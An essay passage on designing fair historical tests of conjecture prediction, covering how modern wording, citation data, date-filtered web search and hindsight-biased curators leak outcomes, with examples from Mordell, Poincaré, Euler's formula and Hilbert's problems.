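These records are best for testing predictions about a recent list of problems. A tester could take the 100 open statements in the first Formal Conjectures snapshot and ask which would be settled by a given date. Three had already been answered before the snapshot, and 14 of the other 97 (about 14%) have been settled so far.

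Such a list doesn't represent mathematics as a whole. Number theory accounts for 4,689 of the 7,559 statements in Formal Conjectures, or 62%, partly because a conjecture is much easier to include if Mathlib already has the definitions it needs. A proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, required more than 10,000 lines of additional code, according to Xena.

Predictions about whether conjectures are true are harder to test with such a recent freeze date, because few of the conjectures have been settled since then, and those few may be unusually easy to prove or refute. For a freeze date such as 1900 or 1980, the predictor should read the publications of the period. The tester can still use a formal library to check the outcome, as long as the predictor never sees the library.

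## Wording the conjecture as it was understood at the time

Even when every document in the corpus dates from before T, the tester still has to write the question, and the easiest wording to find is modern. Modern wording can reveal what happened to the conjecture through the name it gives the conjecture, its definitions, its sentence structure or the answers it offers.

### Names

A question limited to what was known in 1980 gives away the answer if it uses a later name that calls the conjecture a theorem. In a 1922 paper, Louis Mordell conjectured that a curve has only finitely many rational points, which are points whose coordinates are fractions, if it is, in MacTutor's words, "of genus greater than unity". The genus is a whole number that measures how complicated a curve is. The circle $x^2+y^2=1$ has genus 0 and infinitely many rational points, such as (3/5, 4/5), while $x^4+y^4=1$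 has genus 3. Gerd Faltings proved the conjecture in 1983, and a heading in Konstantinou (2026), *Faltings' Abel Prize*, gives both dates and both names, Mordell's conjecture and Faltings' theorem. Similarly, the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, which links elliptic curves to highly symmetric functions, became the modularity theorem after mathematicians completed its proof around 2000.

A conjecture's old name can also be a clue to whether it is true. Mathematicians often rename a conjecture after proving it, but a refuted one, like Euler's, keeps the word "conjecture" in its name. Suppose that 60 of 100 settled conjectures are true and that half of those 60 now have "theorem" in their names. Of the other 70, only 30 are true, so a predictor can lower its probability from 60% to 43% based on the word "conjecture" alone.

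In older texts, a statement called a "theorem" may not have been proved. Fermat's Last Theorem had its name long before Wiles proved it. In *Mathematical Problems* (1902), the English text of his 1900 lecture on open problems, Hilbert calls the continuum hypothesis "a very plausible theorem" and adds that nobody has managed to prove it. A predictor familiar with modern usage might assume such a statement had been proved. It is safer to give every statement a neutral label, such as "Statement 17", and to call it an assertion.

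The statement a name refers to can also change. Mordell's original conjecture was about fractions. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Mordell conjecture* says that "at present (1982)" the name meant the same claim for a much larger class of number systems. The summary of Chambert-Loir (2021), *La conjecture de Mordell*, a history of the problem, also uses a wider version, although it dates the conjecture to 1922. The wider version is right for a freeze at the end of 1982, but for 1925 it would reveal that mathematicians later thought the claim strong enough to extend.

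None of this made the outcome obvious at the time. In a 1979 comment quoted in nLab's *Mordell conjecture*, André Weil warned that finding the alternative improbable was not an argument.

### Definitions that counterexamples changed

Euler noticed in 1750 that the numbers of corners V, edges E and faces F of a polyhedron seem always to satisfy

$$V-E+F=2$$

A cube, for example, has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The philosopher Imre Lakatos told the story of this formula as a classroom dialogue in *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963). One pupil presents a shape that breaks the formula, and another replies that the shape was never a polyhedron and adds a condition to the definition to exclude it. Lakatos called this *monster-barring*. His footnotes name the real mathematicians who did this.

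| Shape | V − E + F | Who noted the exception | Condition that excludes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | 4 | Simon Lhuilier, 1812–13 | A point can move over the whole surface without leaving it (Ernest de Jonquières, 1890) |
| Two tetrahedra sharing an edge | 3 | Johann Hessel, 1832 | Exactly two faces meet at each edge (August Möbius, 1865) |
| Two tetrahedra sharing a corner | 3 | Hessel, 1832 | A path can join any two faces without passing through a corner (Möbius, 1865) |
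| Star-shaped solid with 12 pentagrams as faces | −6 | Louis Poinsot, 1809 | The edges of a face meet only at its corners (long disputed) |
| Picture frame | 0 | Lhuilier, 1812–13 | Through any point, some plane cuts the shape in a single polygon (de Jonquières, 1890) |

Each condition in the last column points to an exception that someone had found. A predictor that reads "exactly two faces meet at each edge" can infer that somebody had tried the formula on a shape where more than two did. Lakatos complained that some modern textbooks print Möbius's definition without explaining why it is so cumbersome. A tester who takes the definition from such a book may not realise that it gives the predictor a hint.

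The newer definition can reverse the answer. Suppose T is the end of 1800. Under Adrien-Marie Legendre's 1794 definition, any solid with plane faces is a polyhedron, including the hollow cube, so the claim that the formula always holds is false and y is 0. A modern textbook may state the formula only for convex polyhedra, and then y is 1. Scoring by the modern definition would give a forecaster who correctly doubted the claim of 1800 a worse score than one who trusted it.

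De Jonquières would have objected that nobody in 1800 meant to include shapes like the hollow cube, which he considered two polyhedra, one inside the other. The wording can't settle this, because the people who used the word "polyhedron" had not considered the case. The tester could promise to read printed definitions literally, but would have to make the same promise for every question, because making it only for some would hint at an odd exception. If the text has no definition, or if the outcome depends on a dispute like this one, it is better not to score whether the statement is true. The tester can instead ask whether mathematicians will later narrow the definition.

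The dates also need checking, because Lakatos described the dialogue as "distilled" history. His pupils meet the picture frame after they have adopted Möbius's definition of 1865, but Lhuilier had published that exception about 50 years earlier. Dating exceptions by their order in the dialogue would therefore wrongly place the picture frame after a freeze date of 1850.

### Poincaré's question in two wordings

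Poincaré made two different claims that a careless tester could confuse. The first, in his June 1900 paper *Second Complément à l'Analysis Situs* (Poincaré, 1900), concerns *Betti numbers* and *torsion coefficients*, which measure the holes and twists in a space. He stated, as a theorem whose proof he postponed, that a space in which all these numbers are trivial is a hypersphere, the higher-dimensional version of an ordinary sphere.

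In 1904 he refuted this claim himself by gluing two solid bodies together to make a three-dimensional space V. He then looked at its *fundamental group*, which describes how loops in a space combine and which of them can shrink to a point. In modern notation, two loops a and b generate the group of V, subject to

$$a^4\,b\,a^{-1}\,b=1,\qquad b^{-2}a^{-1}\,b\,a^{-1}=1$$

Betti numbers and torsion coefficients don't depend on the order of the loops, so to compute them we can reduce the equations to $a^3b^2=1$ and $a^{-2}b^{-1}=1$. The second gives $b=a^{-2}$, so the first gives $a=1$ and then $b=1$, and the numbers are trivial. But when order matters, a and b can be nontrivial rotations of an icosahedron and still satisfy the original equations. Some loops in V therefore can't shrink, and V is not a hypersphere.

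Poincaré only then asked the question now called the Poincaré conjecture, whether a space in which every loop can shrink to a point might still fail to be a hypersphere. A tester who looks up "Poincaré conjecture" and uses the modern statement with a freeze date at the end of 1900 will have both the wrong question and the wrong answer, because the claim on record at that date was false and the modern one is true.

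For a freeze at the end of 1904, a version close to Poincaré's own would be:

> Let V be a closed manifold of three dimensions. Can the fundamental group of V reduce to the identical substitution, and V nevertheless fail to be simply connected? ("Simply connected" here means homeomorphic to the hypersphere.)

A statement of the kind found in modern reference works would be:

> The Poincaré conjecture (Perelman, 2003) is that every closed, simply connected 3-manifold is homeomorphic to the 3-sphere. It was the last case of the generalised conjecture to be proved, and it follows from geometrisation.

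| Wording | Phrase | What it gives away or changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1904 | "of three dimensions" | Nothing new: the tester has added it from the context, where Poincaré's examples are three-dimensional |
| 1904 | "nevertheless fail to be" | A hint that exceptions are possible, which readers in 1904 also had because Poincaré had just found one to his first claim |
| 1904 | The note in brackets | Nothing new, since Poincaré explained the term this way in 1900 |
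| Modern | "Poincaré conjecture" | That the question became famous, and that he expected a particular answer, although he only asked |
| Modern | "Perelman, 2003" | That someone proved it, and when |
| Modern | "Every … is" | The direction of the eventual answer, because the question has become an assertion |
| Modern | "simply connected" | No outcome, but the term now means that every loop can shrink |
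| Modern | "last case" | That the claim held in other dimensions and that three was unusually hard |
| Modern | "geometrisation" | The route to the proof, which William Thurston proposed only in the late 1970s |

A modern reader needs the note in brackets to understand the 1904 wording. In today's sense of "simply connected", the question would be whether every loop can shrink in a space where some loop can't, and the answer is trivially no. Poincaré had used the term in the modern sense in 1895. The tester therefore has to establish what a term meant at the time, as well as when it first appeared.

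The standard English translation, *Papers on Topology* (Poincaré, 2009), by John Stillwell, leaves Poincaré's serious mistakes in place and corrects them in footnotes. It is a good source for the text, but unsuitable to give to the predictor as it stands because the footnotes contain later knowledge. Stillwell calls the claim of 1900 erroneous and begins his footnote to the question of 1904 with "Here at last is a (correct) statement of the Poincaré conjecture".

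Wording from the period can also favour one answer, but the tester should keep it because forecasters of the time had it as evidence. Three of Hilbert's problem titles assume an outcome. The thirteenth refers to the "impossibility" of solving seventh-degree equations with functions of two arguments, the fourteenth to a proof that certain systems are finite, and the twenty-first to a proof that certain differential equations exist. Later work contradicted all three assumptions, at least as the problems are usually read. Using only a neutral question would hide Hilbert's expectation from the predictor, so the tester can quote the original title beside it.

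### Answers that nobody could list yet

In his tenth problem, Hilbert asked mathematicians "to devise a process" that determines, in finitely many operations, whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients and any number of unknowns has a solution in whole numbers. Describing such a process would be enough to show that one exists, but proving that none exists requires a definition that covers every possible process. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing supplied such definitions only in 1936. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such process exists, with a method that uses the Fibonacci numbers, according to ProofWiki's *Hilbert 23/10*.

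A modern version would ask whether the problem is "decidable". For a freeze at the end of 1900, the wording should keep "process", because "decidable" reveals that mathematicians later developed a theory of what no procedure can do, and that someone thought this problem belonged to it.

The possible answers should include "someone will prove that no such process exists", as well as "someone will find a process" and "nobody will". Hilbert said in the same lecture that a problem could be settled by proving its solution impossible, and gave squaring the circle as an example. A forecaster in 1900 could therefore have understood this third answer, even though nobody could yet have said exactly what such a proof would need to rule out.

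The continuum hypothesis is harder to word. In Hilbert's version, every infinite collection of real numbers can be paired off one-to-one either with the whole numbers or with all the real numbers, so no size lies between the two. The natural answers in 1900 were true and false. But the hypothesis turned out to be independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and Ernst Zermelo didn't publish the first version of those axioms until 1908.

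Mathematicians did have a precedent in geometry, where they knew that Euclid's other axioms neither prove nor refute the axiom of parallels. Hilbert mentioned it among the old problems that had been solved in an unexpected sense. A perceptive forecaster might have suspected that the continuum hypothesis would also turn out to be neither provable nor refutable, but could not have named the axioms involved. The tester can allow for this by adding "none of these" to the possible answers.

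Suppose a forecaster in 1900 gives 0.7 to "true", 0.2 to "false" and 0.1 to "none of these". The outcome is the third option, so the Brier score is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.81 = 1.34. A forecaster who took the precedent from geometry more seriously and gave 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 would score 0.78. Without the third option, neither forecast could be scored.

"None of these" has to appear under every question, because if it appeared under only some, it would hint that those had strange outcomes. The tester should also define "false" to mean that some collection of an intermediate size exists. When Hilbert discussed the axioms of arithmetic, he counted a proposition about the real numbers as true only if it followed from the axioms. On that view an independent statement is not true, so without this definition a forecaster who answered "false" could claim to have been right.

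| Problem | End of 1900 | End of 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Hilbert's tenth | A process; a proof that there is none; none of these | An algorithm; a proof that there is none; none of these |
| Continuum hypothesis | True; false; none of these | Provable from ZFC; refutable from ZFC; independent of ZFC; none of these |

By 1950 Gödel had ruled out a refutation from ZFC, assuming the axioms are consistent. Refutation can stay as an option because the predictor can find his result in the corpus.

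### History, heritage and modern notation

Historians of mathematics have long argued about how far to modernise old texts. In a 1990 article, quoted by Corry in *Calculating the Limits of Poetic License*, Ivor Grattan-Guinness complained about writers who confuse "How did we get here?" with "What happened in the past?" He called the study of the first question *heritage* and that of the second *history*. As Fraser and Schroter (2019) explain in *Past, Present, and Anachronism in the Historiography of Mathematics*, people who study heritage judge old mathematics in the light of recent theories and look for the gradual emergence of a modern concept, while those who study history try to explain why a development happened. In a passage quoted in *Constructing projective modules* (2024), Grattan-Guinness adds that history should cover what did not happen, including false starts and missed opportunities.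 He considered both heritage and history legitimate and objected only to confusing them.

The predictor should get the history, meaning the conjecture as it was understood at the time, because describing it as a step towards a modern theorem removes most of the uncertainty. The tester needs the heritage, or the conjecture's relation to later mathematics, to score the prediction. For example, someone has to decide whether the statement Faltings proved in 1983 is the one Mordell wrote in 1922.

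The historian Sabetai Unguru took a stricter view, arguing that putting ancient mathematics into modern form destroys it as history. For example, Euclid states that if a straight line is cut at any point, the square on the whole equals the squares on the two pieces plus twice the rectangle they contain. Today we write this as $(a+b)^2=a^2+b^2+2ab$. Van Brummelen (2017), in *History of Mathematics and the Forgotten Century*, points out that the algebra changes the impact the theorem would have had.

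New notation can also change the amount of work a proof takes. Another of Euclid's propositions (IX.8) says that in a sequence of numbers that starts at 1 and grows by a constant ratio, the third number is a square, the fourth is a cube and the seventh is both. Euclid had to argue for this. In exponential notation the sequence is $1, a, a^2, a^3, a^4, a^5, a^6$, and the result is immediate because the seventh term, $a^6$, is both $(a^3)^2$ and $(a^2)^3$. In a historical test, new notation can therefore bring a statement within the computation budget and turn an open question into an easy exercise.

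*Mathematical conquerors, Unguru polarity, and the task of history* (2020) rejects the view that historians and mathematicians are polar opposites and questions Unguru's ban on exponents in this proposition. *Cauchy, infinitesimals and ghosts of departed quantifiers* (2017) argues that modern axioms for Euclid's procedures help readers understand and appreciate them. *Toward a history of mathematics focused on procedures* (2016) proposes separating past mathematicians' procedures from modern accounts of what numbers or points are. On this view, a historian may use modern symbols to describe Euler's steps without crediting him with modern foundations. *Gregory's sixth operation* (2016) doesn't take sides on Unguru, but notes that a historian who has adopted a modern framework must still ask which one best fits the old text.

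Poincaré's papers support the case for modern notation. He wrote + for combining loops even though their order matters, and Stillwell kept the sign while admitting that the choice was debatable. A modern reader expects a + b to equal b + a. Anyone who reads Poincaré's equations for V that way will conclude that both loops are trivial, and so is V's fundamental group, when he showed that the group is nontrivial. A predictor that made this mistake would lose points for misreading a symbol, so its score would be a poor measure of its judgement. The problem gets worse if the tester compares results for 1800, 1900 and 1980, because the oldest questions would be the hardest to read.

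How much a modern concept reveals about later mathematics depends partly on whether mathematicians were bound to arrive at it. *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022) discusses two models from the philosopher Ian Hacking, in which a discipline develops either like a butterfly, whose form is already set in the egg, or like Latin, which could have turned into different languages. If the present definition of a polyhedron was inevitable, using it to word an earlier conjecture would add little information. The long dispute over whether hollow cubes and picture frames are polyhedra suggests that it wasn't inevitable, in which case the definition contains decisions that mathematicians had yet to make.

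A translation into modern language or notation is acceptable if it covers the same objects and permits the same answers as the original, uses no concept or condition introduced after T, and doesn't supply part of the proof.

| Original | Modern version | Acceptable for a freeze at the end of 1904? |
|---|---|---|
| S − A + F = 2, from the French for corners and edges | V − E + F = 2 | Yes, only the letters change |
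| "Variété" | "Manifold" | Yes, if the reader understands that Poincaré mostly had smooth spaces in mind |
| + for combining loops | Multiplication | Yes, and it prevents a serious misreading |
| Betti numbers "equal to 1" | Betti numbers equal to 0 | Yes, with a note that Poincaré's numbers were one higher than today's |
| Trivial Betti numbers and torsion coefficients | Trivial homology groups | No, because Emmy Noether introduced these groups only in 1925 |
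| "Process" | "Turing machine" | No, this dates from 1936 |

### Preparing the question

The following steps are a proposal.

1. Start from the earliest text that states the conjecture, and check whether that copy has later additions. Hilbert lectured in August 1900, but the English version of 1902 has a footnote saying that Max Dehn has since solved the third problem. With a freeze on the day of the lecture, that footnote gives the answer. If the original is in another language, work from it and use a published translation only as a check.

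2. List the technical terms and find the first use of each in the sense the question needs. If a term is too recent, replace it with one from the period or describe the idea in ordinary words. "Fundamental group" is fine for 1904, since Poincaré introduced the idea in the 1890s.

3. Restore the original conditions. Remove any that later authors added to avoid counterexamples, and undo any extension to more general cases. If the statement had already changed by T, use the latest version published by then and include the earlier one in the corpus.

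4. List the answers that a person could have described at T, and add "none of these". Keep the order of the answers the same for every question, or randomise it.

5. Give the finished question to a second person who knows the subject but has not seen the modern version, and ask for an explanation in modern terms. Also ask how the question applies to a few specific examples. For Poincaré's, these could be the hypersphere, his space V and an ordinary three-dimensional torus. If the checker thinks that V would answer the question of 1904, the wording has failed, because some loops in V can't shrink. This person may know the outcome, since they make no prediction.

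The tester should keep the original wording, the final wording and the reason for each change, so that others can see which changes may reflect hindsight.

### Guessing the outcome from the statement alone

A tester who knows whether a conjecture turned out to be true may not notice hints in its wording. The tester should therefore show the statement to other people, without the corpus, the date or the author, and ask them to guess whether it turned out to be true. Paleka and colleagues used the same idea when they gave a small language model forecasting questions without any news.

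The statements should come in pairs, one true and one false, with the same logical form and from the same field and roughly the same decade. "Every number has this property" and "some number has this property" make a bad pair, because a single number can refute the first or prove the second. Readers then choose the statement in each pair that they think is true, and would be right half the time by guessing.

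The tester should leave out pairs of conjectures in which one implies the other. Poincaré's claims of 1900 and 1904 have the same author and subject, and only the second is true, but for closed three-dimensional spaces the first implies the second, because if every loop can shrink to a point, the Betti numbers and torsion coefficients are trivial too. The second therefore can't be false if the first is true, so a reader who knows that exactly one of them is true can pick the second by logic alone.

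With 40 pairs, a reader who guesses gets 26 or more right only about 4% of the time, so a score of 26 is worth investigating. Detecting smaller leaks takes many more pairs. If the wording lets readers choose correctly 60% of the time, the tester needs about 150 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the leak, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. One field may not have enough refuted conjectures, so the tester may have to combine fields.

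A good score doesn't prove that the wording gives away the answer, because the reader may have good mathematical judgement, which the test tries to measure. The tester can separate the two by preparing each statement in both its period and its modern wording and showing each reader only one version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers choose correctly in 66% of pairs with the modern wording and 56% with the period wording. The 10-point difference comes from the rewording. The other 6 points above the 50% expected from guessing could come from judgement, chance or clues still in the period wording.

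After answering, readers should say which statements they recognised, and the tester should exclude their answers about those statements. The tester can also give the test to language models, but they will recognise many famous conjectures however they are worded. It also helps to test a much simpler program that uses only features such as the statement's length, the number of conditions and whether it begins with "every". If that program beats chance on pairs it has not seen before, its success can't come from mathematical judgement.

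If the wording leaks the answer, the tester should revise it and try it on new readers. The tester should not simply drop the conjectures that readers guessed correctly, because some of those were easy for good mathematical reasons, and without them every predictor would look worse than it is.

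## Removing hindsight from citations, search and selection

The literature on a famous conjecture can run to thousands of papers, more than most predictors can read, so a person or program has to choose among them. That choice can hint at the answer even if every paper predates it.

Suppose a predictor whose knowledge ends in 1980 is given ten papers to help it judge Fermat's Last Theorem. One is by Yves Hellegouarch, who in the 1970s studied elliptic curves built from hypothetical solutions of Fermat's equation. Frey's proposal in the mid-1980s started from the same curves. Hellegouarch's work was public by 1980, so it belongs in the corpus. But few people at the time would have ranked it among the ten most useful papers, and anyone who does so today probably knows how Wiles's proof went.

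### Citation counts

Databases often rank papers by how many others cite them. They also suggest related papers by *co-citation*, the number of later papers that cite a given pair together. Both counts keep growing after T, so they can contain information from after T even for a paper published in 1958.

In this invented example, the freeze date is the end of 1970. In 1985, paper P proves the conjecture by combining the methods of B and D, and Q, R and S build on the proof.

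| Paper | Year | Cites | Citations at the end of 1970 | Citations today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1955 | – | 3 | 4 |
| B | 1958 | – | 1 | 5 |
| C | 1962 | A | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1966 | A, C | 0 | 4 |
| E | 1969 | A, B, C | 0 | 0 |
| P | 1985 | B, D | – | 3 |
| Q | 1987 | B, D, P | – | 0 |
| R | 1990 | A, B, D, P | – | 0 |
| S | 1994 | B, D, P | – | 0 |

A program that picks the three most cited of the five old papers would choose A, B and C using 1970 citation counts, but A, B and D using today's. Co-citations reveal even more, because four papers now cite B and D together and none had by 1970. A tool that uses today's co-citations to suggest related papers would offer D to anyone reading B, which points to the combination that proved the conjecture.

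Deleting P, Q, R and S from the corpus isn't enough if B keeps its count of five. The tester has to remove them from the citation data too and count again:

$$c_T(p)=\#\{q : q\ \text{cites}\ p\ \text{and}\ k_q\le T\}$$

Here $k_q$ is the date the citing paper q became public. For co-citations, q must cite both papers. The tester should take each reference list from the version available at T, and should also use the reduced data to recalculate any scores that give more weight to citations from highly cited papers.

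The recalculated counts are fair evidence, because a patient reader in 1970 could have compiled them. But the list of papers can still reflect hindsight. If a database creates records of old papers from the reference lists of newer ones, D may be on the list only because P cited it. It is safer to take the list from the review journals of the period and use the database only for the citations.

### How well date filters work

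Many tests of AI forecasting let the model search the web and rely on the search engine's date filter to exclude later pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each, and set Google's filter to the day the question opened. Google returned 38,879 pages, about 100 per question. DuckDuckGo gave usable results for 389 of the questions, totaling 34,454 pages.

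The language model gpt-oss-120b then compared each page with the question and its answer, and rated the leakage from 0 to 4. Two people also rated 134 of the pages. The model's ratings matched theirs 76% of the time (counting 0 and 1 as the same), and most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

| Questions with at least one page containing | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Later information on the topic (1 or higher) | 98.5% | 98.2% |
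| A weak hint (2 or higher) | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| A major clue (3 or higher) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer itself (4) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues gave the same model pages from the Google search and asked it 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its training cutoff. Its average Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages (0.244), and 0.108 with only the pages rated 3 or 4. All 93 questions had at least one page that gave the answer, so the average effect would be smaller across a set that included questions without such pages. The model that made the forecasts also rated the pages, so it may have misread some of them in the same way both times.

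The audit found four ways for later information to get past the filters, and each could also affect tests in mathematics. The last column uses a hypothetical test of the Gaussian correlation inequality, with a freeze date at the end of 2013, before Royen's proof.

| Cause | Example from the audit | Possible example in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Updated page | A missile database first published in 2017 included North Korean launches up to 2023 | A list of open problems from 2008 has a later note about Royen's proof |
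| Related content beside the text | A 2016 article had a link about a missile launch in December 2023 | The web page of the 1977 paper on two dimensions lists Royen's among the papers that cite it |
| Wrong date | A page marked as last updated in 2020 stated that Finland joined NATO in 2023 | Lecture notes dated 2010 have a section on Royen's proof |
| Absence | A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran from 1951 to 2025 mentioned no war | A current catalogue of counterexamples in probability has none for the inequality |

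Absence is the hardest of these to remove because there is no sentence to delete. El Lahib and colleagues never rated it above 3 because an omission can have other explanations.

A missing paper can also reveal hindsight, even in a corpus with no later documents. If the tester removes a 1958 paper because it looks too much like the eventual proof, other papers in the corpus will still cite it, and a predictor may infer that the missing paper was important. The tester should therefore remove papers based only on their dates.

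Paleka and colleagues note that the original version of an updated page might have pointed to the wrong answer. Removing the page hides that misleading evidence, which can also make a predictor look better than it is, so the tester should restore the old version where one survives.

Leakage was more common for older questions. Later information appeared in 46% of the Google pages with a 2021 cutoff and 27% with a 2025 cutoff, probably because the older pages had more time to change. The audit didn't test cutoffs as early as 1980, but a filtered web search would probably leak even more with those.

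### Searching again after the answer is known

Date filters can fail within a few weeks. In *FORECASTGYM*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved what four commercial search services returned for 150 open prediction-market questions in September 2026. After the outcomes were known, they repeated some of the searches for 60 of the questions, with and without date filters. They then asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to forecast from the filtered results and, for comparison, from the saved ones.

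| Search results | Outcome all but stated, no filter | Outcome all but stated, with filter | Brier score with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exa | 90% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Tavily | 87% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Serper | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, saved before the outcome | 10% | – | 0.224 |

Exa gave no date for 61% of its results, and its filter let all of these through. The fourth service, Parallel, had no filter that could exclude later pages. The 10% for the saved results consists mostly of answers that were already public and of false alarms by the model that checked for leaks.

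Saving results while a question is open solves the problem for new questions, but not for a freeze date such as 1980.

A second filter can remove many of the leaks that a date filter misses. In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a language model checks each date-filtered result for later information without seeing the question or its answer. They had another model check 10,000 of the results that passed, and it flagged 137 (1.37%). Human reviewers confirmed that all 137 contained leaks and found none in 1,000 of the unflagged results.

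This rate is per result, and a predictor usually reads several. If leaks were independent, the chance of seeing at least one would be about 10% for a predictor that read eight results and about 75% for one that read 100. The filter also kept only 40–43% of the results. With it, four models that Ma and colleagues tested scored 13 to 16 points lower (out of 100) than with date filtering alone. Some of that loss may come from missing legitimate evidence, because the filter also removed schedules and speculation about later events.

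The low rate may not hold in mathematics. Both the filter and the audit look for events from after the cutoff, and a page that contains only Lander and Parkin's equation mentions no such events, so both could miss it.

### Rankings that reflect later interests

Even if a filter removed every later page, a search engine would still use today's methods to rank the old ones. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and found US politics near the top. One page explained how the Electoral College works, which has little to do with that date unless one knows about the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Wuhan's Institute of Virology featured prominently in results for "wuhan" from before December 2018, as did conflict in the Middle East in results for "October 7" from before 2022. For comparison, they searched for "June 18", also limited to before 2022, and got largely neutral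 results that didn't mention the Battle of Waterloo, which was fought on that date.

Paleka and colleagues present these cases as strong hypotheses because they couldn't compare the results with rankings from the time. The same effect in mathematics could put Hellegouarch's papers near the top of a search for pre-1980 work on Fermat's Last Theorem.

The choice of sources can affect forecast accuracy as much as the choice of model. Tao and colleagues found that their four search services returned mostly different web addresses, with about four in five appearing in only one service's results. Switching services changed Gemini's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the best and worst of four models using the same service differed by 0.027.

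### Curators who know the proof

A tester can avoid search engines by asking a mathematician to choose the papers, but someone who knows the proof may struggle to judge which papers would have looked important before it was found. Psychologists call the general problem *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. The review *Hindsight Bias* (2012) counts more than 800 papers on it.

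In the classic hindsight experiments from 1975, students read a 150-word account of an event with four possible outcomes (Fischhoff, 2003, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of the original article). One group didn't learn the outcome. Each of four other groups read that a different outcome had happened, so three of them had false information. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, based on the account.

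One account concerned a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Students told, falsely, that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38%, compared with 21% among those who weren't told an outcome. In all 24 comparisons across the study, participants gave an outcome a higher probability when told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

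The students' ratings of how important each fact in the account was are more relevant to choosing papers. On a seven-point scale, students who didn't know the outcome gave 4.28 to the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Those told that the British had won gave it 5.78, and those told that the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. A curator who knows Wiles's proof may similarly overrate an old paper on elliptic curves.

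In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome but asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who had never heard it. Their ratings of the facts also depended on which outcome they had been told.

Attempts to repeat this second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online replication atlas, lists one success and two failures. The successful replication, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found a moderately large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, a preregistered study of 431 participants in Brazil by Seda and colleagues (2025), is also titled *Hindsight Bias*. It reports no significant difference in its main test and an overall effect of only 0.12. The other failure, a 2024 study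 by Pinto, also looked at depressive symptoms and reports its main result in almost the same words, so the two studies may not be independent.

Chen and colleagues also repeated a related 1977 experiment with 608 participants and found an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

There is also evidence that people can set aside a known outcome when asked. In an experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew the outcome initially gave it an average probability of 59%. When asked to answer as if they didn't know it, they lowered this to 49%, a drop about as large as the usual bias.

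Hindsight bias therefore seems real, but its size varies, and people may be able to correct for some of it. None of these experiments involved experts choosing documents. A tester can't know how well a particular curator corrects for knowing the outcome, so it is better to find curators who don't know the outcome.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most reliable protection against later web pages is a *closed index*, a search tool that covers only the frozen corpus. The tester has to collect and date the documents first, and the predictor can't find anything the tester missed.

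The index also needs a way to rank documents that doesn't depend on later knowledge. Paleka and colleagues suggest a simple word-matching method called TF-IDF, which gives a word w in document d the weight

$$\text{tf}(w,d)\times\log\frac{N}{n_w}$$

Here tf(w, d) is how often the word appears in the document, N is the number of documents in the corpus, and $n_w$ is the number that contain the word. In a corpus of 1,000 papers, if 500 contain "equation" and 10 contain "elliptic", each use of "elliptic" counts nearly seven times as much as a use of "equation". The tester should calculate N and $n_w$ from the frozen corpus, because words become more or less common as mathematics changes.

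Word matching can miss papers that use different terms for the same idea. A search for "homology groups" would find nothing by Poincaré, who wrote about Betti numbers. Tao and colleagues tested a similar method, BM25, on their saved results. Gemini's final forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.249 when it searched the results with BM25 and 0.227 when it read all of them, although the difference could be due to chance.

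An *embedding model* handles synonyms better because it turns texts into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. But a current model has been trained on later texts, so it may reflect connections made in them, such as by placing Fermat's equation close to elliptic curves. Paleka and colleagues suggest using older models, but warn that these may find much less. For a freeze date such as 1980, no suitable model from the time exists, so someone would have to train one on texts from before then.

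Another option is to include documents by a fixed rule, such as everything that a review journal listed before T under the headings it used for papers on the conjecture. This removes most of the curator's discretion, but it can produce a very large corpus with much irrelevant material. The tester must choose the headings without hindsight. Adding "elliptic curves" for Fermat's Last Theorem would reintroduce hindsight, unless the journal had already filed papers on the theorem under that heading before T.

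If the corpus still needs a curator, it should be someone who doesn't know the outcome. This is practical for an obscure conjecture, but almost every number theorist knows that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved. For famous conjectures, a mathematician from another field could apply written criteria, but might miss papers whose relevance only a specialist would see. The tester should ask each curator afterwards whether they knew or guessed the outcome, and replace the selections of those who did.

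Finally, the tester should give as much room to approaches that failed as to the one that worked. For the four colour conjecture at the end of 1940, a tester with room for 60 papers could include 20 on Kempe's approach, 20 on Tait's, and 20 on George Birkhoff's, which was to count the possible colourings of a map. The tester should take the list of approaches from surveys written before T. If the predictor does its own searches, the tester can require some of them to be for evidence against the likely answer, as Tao and colleagues did for every question.

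Equal shares can give too much weight to an approach that few people took seriously at the time. The tester could instead divide the space according to how many papers each approach had produced in the ten years before T. Neglected ideas would then get little space, even if they later proved important, but forecasters at the time faced the same imbalance.

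## Predictors that never saw the outcome

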